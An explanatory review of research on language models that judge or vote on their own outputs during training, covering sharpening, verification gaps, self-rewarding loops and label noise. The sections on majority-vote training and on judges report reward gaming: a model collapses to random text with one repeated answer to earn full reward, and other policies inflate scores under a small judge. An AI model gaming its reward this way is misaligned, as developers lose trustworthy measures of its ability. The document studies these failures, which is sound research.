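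In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges, and changing the judge alone changed its scores substantially. Combining several judges worked better than using any single judge, both on health questions and on GPQA-Diamond, but only when the method weighted confident judges more heavily and discarded responses on which the judges disagreed. A plain average did no better than the best single judge. An independent judge doesn't always confirm the gains. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), some policies scored higher and higher with the small judge used in training, while their scores from a much larger judge collapsed.

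Few studies have checked these gains directly with human raters. The clearest is still the 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which raters preferred policies trained with AI feedback to a baseline without that training.

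## Where can improvement come from when a model judges itself?

A separate judge can improve a policy by supplying information that the policy lacks, as PairRM did with what it had learned from human choices. A model that judges its own responses has no such source, and the data-processing inequality seems to rule out any gain. This inequality is a standard theorem that processing data can't increase the information they carry about something else.

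*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) writes out the argument for a training loop. Let P_t stand for the model's parameters after t rounds, Q_t for the training data it generates from them, and X for the ability the developer wants. The mutual information I(X; P_t) measures how much knowing P_t reduces uncertainty about X. If neither generation nor training uses any other signal about X, then

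I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t, Q_t) = I(X; P_t).

The inequality holds because training computes the new parameters from the old ones and the data, and the equality holds because the data come only from the old parameters and random noise. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that finite samples and imperfect training usually make the inequality strict, so a closed loop tends to lose information. The assumption about where the data come from fails when a signal about X enters from outside, such as human data, an answer key, or a developer's written principles for judging.

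The inequality is correct, but it also counts information that the model can't readily use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so it contains all the information about them, but finding 83 and 97 still takes computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same point that more computation can improve access to information without adding to the total.

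### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to answer the objection. They argue that self-training brings a computational gain because models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one. Training can make a model more likely to produce the responses it recognises as good.

A model can fail to find the response to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model starts its response with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly between two endings, so each complete response has a probability of 0.30. After B only one ending is possible, so that response has a probability of 0.40 and is the most likely of the three. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, starts with A and therefore misses the most likely response. Computing the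 probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case for long responses, so no known method is fast on every instance.

Huang and colleagues therefore study a very simple self-reward, the log-probability under the starting model π₀:

r_self(y | x) = log π₀(y | x).

Sharpening means training a model to concentrate its probability on the responses with the highest self-reward. A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ. Once that probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always finds the response.

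This definition does not involve correctness, so its link to correctness is an empirical assumption. Huang and colleagues tested it by drawing 50 responses per prompt and keeping the most likely one. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every pairing of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on every task for at least one model, though not for all of them. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so the selection favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

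A method that involves no training gives further evidence that the gain is computational. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes work by Karan and Du, who sample from a sharpened version of a model's distribution. Their method's accuracy on reasoning tasks is competitive with strong reinforcement learning, so the untrained model must already have contained what it needed for those answers.

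### Training on the model's own favourites

One family of algorithms uses supervised fine-tuning to build this selection into the model. For each prompt, the model generates N responses, the developer keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and the model learns to imitate it. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the best of 50 responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 19% relative to greedy decoding. The gain was 12% on a set of logic questions and under 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint in each run.

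This method can only imitate responses that turn up in the sample. If the most likely response has a probability of 1%, 100 samples miss it 37% of the time and 300 samples miss it 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty by a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / π₀(y* | x),

where y* is the most likely response. They prove that any method that only samples from the starting model and scores the samples needs, in the worst case, about C × log|Π| / ε² samples, ignoring logarithms of C and ε. Here |Π| is again the number of policies that training could produce. Fine-tuning on the best of N comes close to this limit, so no cleverer use of the same samples could do much better in the worst case. Choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt does help, and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε.

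For long responses, C can be huge. If the model gives each of the 100 tokens in the response it rates highest a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and C is about 38,000. Often a response rated almost as high would do just as well, and Huang and colleagues show that finding one requires much less coverage.

The other family uses reinforcement learning, with log π₀ as the reward and the usual penalty β on drift. The exact solution raises every probability to a power and rescales:

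π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Setting β = 1 squares the probabilities, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response. A version of DPO can fit this solution from pairs of responses. It still depends on coverage and also needs a clear gap in probability between the two most likely responses, because responses with similar probabilities have similar rewards.

But reinforcement learning can explore. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, an algorithm that draws new samples as the policy changes and adds a bonus for exploration. Its guarantee replaces C with a measure of how hard it is to predict the scores of untried responses from those of tried ones. In the worst case, this measure is no better than coverage. When d known features describe each response and a weighted sum of them determines its log-probability, a modest number of well-chosen responses reveals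 the weights, and therefore the most likely response. In some such cases, fine-tuning on samples from the starting model would need exponentially many samples in d, whereas XPO needs only polynomially many. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the example is stylised, since anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model just by scaling them up.

### The ceiling

Sharpening makes a model more likely to give its favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right. Take two questions and treat each possible answer as a single response. On question 1 the right answer has a probability of 0.45, and two wrong ones have 0.30 and 0.25. On question 2 the right answer has 0.35, a popular wrong one has 0.40, and another wrong one has 0.25. Raising the probabilities to higher and higher powers gives:

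| Power | Right answer, question 1 | Right answer, question 2 | Popular wrong answer, question 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 45% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 36% | 46% | 46% |
| 8 | 95% | 25% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 94% | 53% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With complete sharpening, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model's favourite answer is right, here one out of two. Accuracy reaches 60% before falling to that level because the clear favourite on question 1, which is right, gains probability quickly, while the slight favourite on question 2, which is wrong, gains it more slowly. A developer could get higher accuracy by stopping at the right moment, but would need an answer key to find it.

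The response that is selected depends on the self-reward. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through twenty different derivations, each with a probability of 3%, and a wrong answer through a single short response with a probability of 10%. Log-probability selects the wrong answer, while majority voting, which rewards the most common final answer among the samples, selects the right one with 60% of the votes.

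He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove the corresponding result for majority voting. An ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). If the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

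The ceiling depends on the model and the questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, and on 73% of those from AIME 2024, a much harder competition. A model sharpened completely toward those majority answers would score 74% and 27%.

### How one question can help another

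A network uses the same parameters for every question, but the ceiling argument treats each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with 64 to 128 questions per update, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

Wrong labels distort the update from such a batch less than one would expect from their number. The updates from correct labels point in partly similar directions, so their sum grows in proportion to B, the number of questions. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong majorities point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as √B. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the expected update from an answer key, within measurement error.

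Many individual rewards are also right even when the label is wrong. If the majority answer is 12 and the true answer is 15, a response of 9 correctly gets no reward. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case where only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were.

To test whether the ceiling could move, Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on problems it had not trained on. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer had been wrong on 66, and after training it was right on 13 of those. That is about three times as many as would become right by chance if the unchanged model were sampled again. Only about 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. The model applied knowledge it already had to questions where it had not been using it, so the result doesn't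 violate the data-processing inequality.

Across all 500 problems, the accuracy of a single response rose by 24 percentage points, but the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from sharpening, in which the model more often gives the answer that already had a majority. Training with an answer key raised majority-vote accuracy to 84.5%. Both results come from short training runs of one Qwen model. Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so other models may differ.

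Shared parameters can also do harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models training on majority votes when problems influence one another. In its simulations, the policy collapses once the number of problems exceeds a critical value, unless the model starts out confident.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge a response by reading it and stating whether it is correct. Its verdict then needn't follow the response's probability, so the right answer to question 2 has a chance. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of how much such verdicts help. Let J(π) be the average quality of a policy's responses, measured against gold labels. The judge's score for each response determines a weight w, and reweighting the policy's responses by w gives a new distribution, π_w. With a simple filter, w is 1 for responses the judge accepts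 and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is

gap = J(π_w) − J(π).

Suppose that on question 2 the model accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Right answers make up 35% of its responses but 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.195), or 59%, of those it accepts, so the gap is 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement, here 24 out of 65 points, or 0.37. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. It is positive when the judge tends to give better responses more weight, and zero when the judge accepts good and bad responses equally often, no matter how well the model answers.

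A positive gap in one round doesn't guarantee a good result over many rounds. Suppose instead that the model accepts the popular wrong answer 90% of the time, the right one 80% and the other wrong one 30%. Filtering raises the share of right answers from 35% to 39%, because it removes most instances of the other wrong answer. If the model learns the filtered distribution exactly and keeps judging the same way, the share falls to 21% after ten rounds and continues toward zero. The ceiling for a self-judging model is therefore the share of questions on which its judge scores a right answer highest among the answers the model can produce.

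Song and colleagues identify three conditions for improvement. The model's responses must vary in quality, its judgements must distinguish good from bad, and the update must reproduce the filtered distribution faithfully. If the update loses at most ε_update in quality, then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ gap − ε_update.

They prefer to measure the gap rather than compare accuracy before and after training, because training can raise a score for unrelated reasons. In some of their runs, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the model had learned to put its answer in the format the test required. The gap is close to zero on trivia questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

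### Why the gains slow down

As a model learns to write what its judge would have selected, less remains to be gained from selection. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of differential equations. The solver's uncertainty U_s is the average negative log-probability of the model's responses. The verifier's uncertainty U_v is the same average for responses that the model selects from several of its own, using both its judgement and its confidence. Lower uncertainty counts as greater capability. The gap between the two, G = U_s − U_v, drives both down:

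dU_s/dt = −α (kG − b), dU_v/dt = −β (kG − b).

Time t is measured in training epochs, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to each run. In this model α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for G alone, and its solution is exponential:

G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) × exp(−k(α − β)t) + b/k.

The solver's and verifier's uncertainties approach their limits at the same exponential rate. If k = 1, b = 0, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and the uncertainties start at 10 for the solver and 6 for the verifier, the gap between them shrinks by 18% per epoch and both approach 4. After ten epochs, each has covered 86% of its distance to that limit.

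Sun and colleagues fitted exponentials to ten-epoch runs of Phi-4-mini on mathematics problems and found that the curves explained over 90% of the variation. This is a modest test, since many smooth curves that level off would fit so few points well. They call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they assumed the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and did not derive them from how a network learns. The equations also imply, oddly, that a worse starting solver can lead to a better final one. If the verifier in the example starts at 6 but the solver starts at 12 instead of 10, both end up at 3 instead of 4. The equations may therefore describe the shape of a run better than they predict which model will end up best.

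The predicted limit is on confidence, since the equations contain no term for correctness. Accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell, from 30% to 45% on the MATH training questions. When Sun and colleagues mixed in answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, final accuracy on MATH rose by a further one to three points. Adding these answers had no clear benefit on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly more accurate than the self-trained models.

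### What repeated rounds provably achieve

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, go further and prove guarantees for many rounds of self-training. In each round, the reward is the current model's own log-probability, and a version of DPO fits the next model to sampled pairs. Their central quantity is the condition number,

κ_t = average over prompts of 1 / π_t(y_t* | x),

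where y_t* is the response that the model in round t considers most likely. For the starting model, it is the same as the coverage coefficient C of Huang and colleagues. A completely confident model has a condition number of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a million responses has a condition number of a million.

Their theorem about a single round gives a lower bound on failure. A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. For any algorithm that uses n samples, there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of order

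√( κ₀ × log|Π| / n ).

If κ₀ is 100 and log|Π| is 10, then 100,000 samples give a rate of about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the hard case, most prompts carry no information, and on the rest the favourite is only about twice as likely as each of a great many alternatives.

For T rounds with n samples each, Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of at most 1 − δ is at most of order

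( 1 / (γδ√n) ) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here γ is the smallest log-probability margin between the favourite and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round. The proof shows that each round's condition number depends on the square root of the previous round's, so a large value shrinks quickly. Only the term with κ₀ depends explicitly on the starting model, and it decays exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, which a single round can't reliably do.

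The bound supports that conclusion less than it seems to. The definition of c includes round 0, so the starting model never gives its favourite a probability below c, and κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the one that remains. With κ₀ = 100, c = 0.01 and a million samples per round, the bracketed expression is 20 after one round, 11 after two and 10.1 after three, and it never falls below 10. More rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model gives its favourite a very low probability on even one prompt, c is small and the bound stays large however many rounds follow.

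A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns the final model's confidence in its favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that answers every question with the same false sentence has a condition number κ of 1 and a failure rate of zero. In the two-question example, κ starts at 2.4 and both questions count as failures, because neither favourite has a probability above one half. After complete sharpening, κ is 1 and there are no failures, but the model is always wrong on question 2. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting an external preference. Their theorems show that the model converges to confident, consistent answers, but correctness has to come from its initial preferences. The theorems also don't cover self-judging by rubric, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

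### Adding an outside check

A guarantee about correctness becomes possible when something outside the model checks the answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop in which the model writes solutions, an external check discards the wrong ones, and the model learns from the rest. If accuracy is x in one round, then with high probability it is at least

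F(x) = 1 − γ − A / √(x − B)

in the next. In this formula, γ is the small share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and A and B shrink as the number of questions grows. A more accurate model has more solutions accepted and so gets more training data, which raises the guarantee for the following round.

With invented values of γ = 0.05, A = 0.1 and B = 0.01, a model that starts at 10% accuracy is guaranteed to reach at least 62% after one round, 82% after two and 84% after three, where the guarantee levels off. If it starts below about 2%, too few solutions pass the check and the guarantee gets worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks of moderate difficulty suit this kind of training best.

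The outside check doesn't have to supply the answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that kept majority voting but added a test by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One of the three models trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers.

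## How far do self-judging models get before they stall?

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, grade its own responses and train on the grades. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 model-written examples of grading, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four responses and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

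| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | – | 65.1% | – | 50.7% |
| Round 1: human answers and grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| Round 2: first self-labelled round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| Round 3: second self-labelled round | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

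The initial fine-tuning counts as round 1, so the model supplied its own labels in only two of the three rounds. Over those two rounds, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 doubled, but its answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. In a blind check of 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred later versions to the baseline by growing margins. But accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points on four of five tests with answer keys, including GSM8K. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-judging methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

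The model's judging improved too, although the self-labelled rounds contained no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. But the gain was only three points, compared with nearly 14 from the human-checked examples earlier. The test set had just 541 ranked responses, so some of the three-point gain could be noise.

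The loop also relied on outside models. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training. The quality of the model's judgments depended heavily on how the grading instructions were worded. With a different five-point scale, the model trained only on human answers agreed with human rankings 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%.

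### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the model's judging, because earlier methods trained it to write better responses but not to judge them better. The paper therefore adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, and used 5,000 new prompts in each of four rounds. The model wrote seven responses per prompt and judged each one 11 times. For the response whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgements two at a time, in both orders. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst judgements and on the usual pairs of responses. To keep answers short, each response pair used the shortest response scoring near the top as the winner and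 the longest scoring near the bottom as the loser.

| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with the same length rule | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed close to 2,000 characters on average, so length doesn't explain the rise. The final score is slightly above the 38.8% that SPPO reached from the same original model with PairRM as its oracle.

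The evidence against leaving the judge untrained comes mostly from the fourth and last round. The two methods were less than a point apart after three rounds, but in the fourth, self-rewarding gained 0.6 points and meta-rewarding gained 4.0. The researchers trained the meta-rewarding judge only in the first two rounds, so any benefit in the fourth must have come from skill the judge already had. A fifth round would have shown whether the difference lasted.

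### What a model's own verdicts add

A win rate can't show whether a model's verdicts are right. Song and colleagues checked the verdicts against an answer key. They measured the generation-verification gap, which here is the rise in accuracy when a model keeps only the responses it approves. In their test, 21 base models (with no post-training) answered each GSM8K question 128 times and judged each response once. The table shows the Qwen-1.5 family's results when the models wrote out their reasoning, scored responses from 1 to 10 and kept those scoring at least 8.

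| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap, which adjusts for how much room each question leaves for improvement, tends to grow with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The slope differs between model families, and the absolute gap shows no clear trend. The relationship disappeared in their tests of Qwen models already tuned to follow instructions, which are closer to the models developers usually improve this way.

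Song and colleagues write that small models, including Llama-2 7B and the 0.5B versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, have no positive gap under almost any judging method. Their full results support this only for the Qwen-1.5 model. When the models labelled each response "Correct" or "Incorrect" and kept those with the highest probability of "Correct", Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B up to 2.3. When they judged with written reasoning, both gained less than one point.

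The single-word method is less reliable, though. It lowered the accuracy of the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B by as much as 5.6 points. Different ways of judging make different mistakes, so combining them helps. Requiring a response to pass three kinds of check raised the gap for Qwen-2 72B to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on responses the models themselves had approved, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The 72-billion-parameter model took about as many rounds as the 7-billion one. A larger model may therefore have more to gain from its own verdicts, but it stops improving after about the same number of rounds.

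Sun and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the uncertainty of a model's responses, and these levelled off in the same way. They also compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of training. The fitted coefficient for the solver's improvement was 146 for a version with only general pretraining and basic fine-tuning, but 16 for a version that had already had reinforcement learning. Self-training may therefore improve a model less when it is already well trained.

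Sun and colleagues also varied when they mixed in the DeepSeek-V3 answers that had raised accuracy on MATH, adding them at the start, evenly throughout, or in the eighth of ten epochs. They conclude that the timing hardly matters. That holds for Phi-4-mini, whose three results were within 0.7 points, but Llama-3.2-3B reached 53.5% with early answers and 51.3% with late ones, a difference about two-thirds as large as the average gain from adding the answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote these answers instead of choosing among the student's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a better judge.

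### Tasks on which a model can't check itself

A model may be unable to check answers to a task even when checking is easy in theory. Filling in a large sudoku grid is much harder than verifying a finished one, yet on small four-by-four puzzles, Song and colleagues found that only some of the largest models improved substantially by filtering their own answers. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The researchers suspect that smaller models can check school mathematics because their pretraining data included examples of such checking, but little checking of sudoku.

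On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one point. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found a clear gap between recognising facts and stating them at certain stages of learning. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability to recognise it.

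Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor recognise the right answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not state it, and with still more they could do both. Averaging over many facts can hide this middle stage.

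Davidson and colleagues mainly showed a model either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, whereas a self-training model has to reject its own wrong answers, to which it already assigned enough probability to generate them. If the model can recognise a fact but not state it, the right answer will seldom appear among its samples, so it will seldom have a right answer to select.

Models can also misjudge answers when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but also accepted the old one as correct. Filtering answers by these judgments would do little to remove outdated ones.

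### When the samples become too similar

A judge can only choose among the responses it is given, and self-training makes those less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k responses is right. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k, which means the model had stopped finding some right answers that it used to find occasionally.

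They traced this loss to wrong verdicts. Pass@k no longer fell at large k when an answer key was the judge, but it still fell when Qwen-1.5 72B judged a 7-billion-parameter model. A better but imperfect judge still approves some wrong answers, and the model then converges on them.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that responses become more alike even when every label is right. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, using answer keys to mark the models' own solutions. Accuracy rose but levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds, so the judge's mistakes can't be the only reason runs stall. A closer study of Mistral-7B found that its solutions, both right and wrong, became less varied in wording, meaning and equations.

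These results are compatible because pass@k doesn't fall when a model loses alternative ways of solving a problem but can still solve it. The loss may matter more on unfamiliar problems, where the usual method fails.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and then tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct solutions lowered its accuracy on the algebra problems. DPO raised it, but widened the relative difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems. They conclude that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Their measure doesn't establish that, because it divides the difference by accuracy on the easiest problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on easy problems and from 10% to 11% on hard ones, the measure would rise from 0.75 to 0.78 even though both had improved.

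They also looked at the problems that later versions got right and the first version had got wrong. Given up to 64 attempts, the first version solved nearly all of them, so most of the improvement seems to be sharpening. The test is generous, though, especially on the common-sense questions, because they are multiple choice and 64 guesses would often include the right answer.

### Majority votes that help and then collapse

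*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's verdicts with a vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The votes came from the current model, so the labels changed as it trained.

Training on problems from MATH or from past AIME competitions roughly doubled accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. At its best, the model matched one trained with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with the key eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

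After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward rose sharply at the same moment, because 32 identical answers always match the majority answer.

This is worse than the ceiling on sharpening would suggest, because that ceiling treats each problem separately. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also derives the ceiling for majority votes. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can learn to give one answer to all of them and still earn the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems this is easier to learn than how to do the mathematics.

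They found two ways to avoid the collapse on DAPO. One is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. A set the size of 1% of DAPO was enough. The other is to label the problems once, using the untrained model's votes, and keep those labels throughout. This made training stable and gave about the same accuracy, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.

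In a broader study from March 2026, He and colleagues tested rewards based on the model's own confidence and on votes. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. Changing the training settings did little to delay the fall, and its timing depended mainly on whether the starting model tended to be confident when it was right. The number of steps before collapse can therefore be used to estimate, with little compute, how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with an answer key. He and colleagues also report that performance kept improving when the model checked solutions to problems that are easier to check than to solve, but they call this evidence preliminary.

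Confidence can still be useful over a short run. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) ranked ten solutions by how strongly the model preferred each token of the final answer to the next most likely token. Reinforcement learning on these rankings raised a Qwen 2.5 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.7% to 58.6%. Picking the most confident of ten solutions from the untrained model gave 58.5%, so training removed the need to write ten solutions but hardly improved accuracy over selection. For Phi-2 on a common-sense test, training beat selection by more, 61.1% to 58.9%. On GSM8K, DPO with the same rankings made both models tested less accurate than before.

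Newer methods try to keep a wrong majority from taking over. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes one that requires agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. Another, TTRL-Guard, is designed to intervene when right answers start to disappear from the vote. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

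### Running out of useful questions

A run can also stall because its questions no longer provide a learning signal. Majority-vote training compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem, so when all 32 solutions agree, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The votes soon became nearly unanimous, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. In another study, He and colleagues found that small datasets prevent collapse even if every initial majority is wrong.

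New questions give the model more to learn from, which may be one reason meta-rewarding was still improving in its fourth round. Song and colleagues' models, which reused the same questions, had stalled by then. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the task and the measure of success, to tell whether new questions contributed to the difference.

The difficulty of the questions matters as well as their number. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving through three passes and did about as well as one trained on the full set with an answer key. They could pick out the easy problems without a key by choosing those where the largest majority of the model's answers agreed.

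A model can also write the questions. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, one model writes problems and another solves them. The writer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, which favours problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. But a narrow majority among the solver's answers is usually less reliable than a large one, so R-Zero also favours problems whose labels are more likely to be wrong.

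## How do errors in the labels limit the result?

Whether wrong labels follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. Collecting more labels averages out a judge's random mistakes but does not remove a consistent bias.

### Random errors

Suppose each label comes out reversed with probability f, whatever the two responses are. If the target preference favours a response with probability P, that response wins a labelled comparison with probability

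(1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P) = 1/2 + (1 − 2f) × (P − 1/2).

Flipping each label with probability f multiplies every preference probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2f. Win rates are averages of these probabilities, so their distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor. If f is below one half, no win rate crosses 50%, so the Nash policy stays the same, but the duality gap of every other policy looks smaller than it is.

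When training includes a penalty for drift, flipped labels have the same effect as raising the penalty's weight from β to β/(1 − 2f), where f is the flip rate. This keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A developer who knows f can undo the effect by lowering β.

The main cost is in labels. The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows as one over the square of its distance from 50%, so flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2f)²:

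| Flip rate | An 80% preference looks like | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 68% | 2.8× |
| 0.35 | 59% | 11× |
| 0.45 | 53% | 100× |

This may help explain why a small judge did so well in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Their largest judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time and their smallest 62.7%. If all the disagreements were random flips, training on the smallest judge's labels could give the same result as training on the largest judge's, but it would take about five times as many labels.

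DPO needs a correction to get this benefit in full. It fits the log-odds of each preference, and flips don't shrink log-odds evenly. With a flip rate of 0.2, an 80% preference loses 46% of its log-odds and a 95% preference loses 59%, so the scores implied by the policy come out distorted as well as smaller. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each pair with

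[ (1 − f) × loss(y⁺ over y⁻) − f × loss(y⁻ over y⁺) ] / (1 − 2f).

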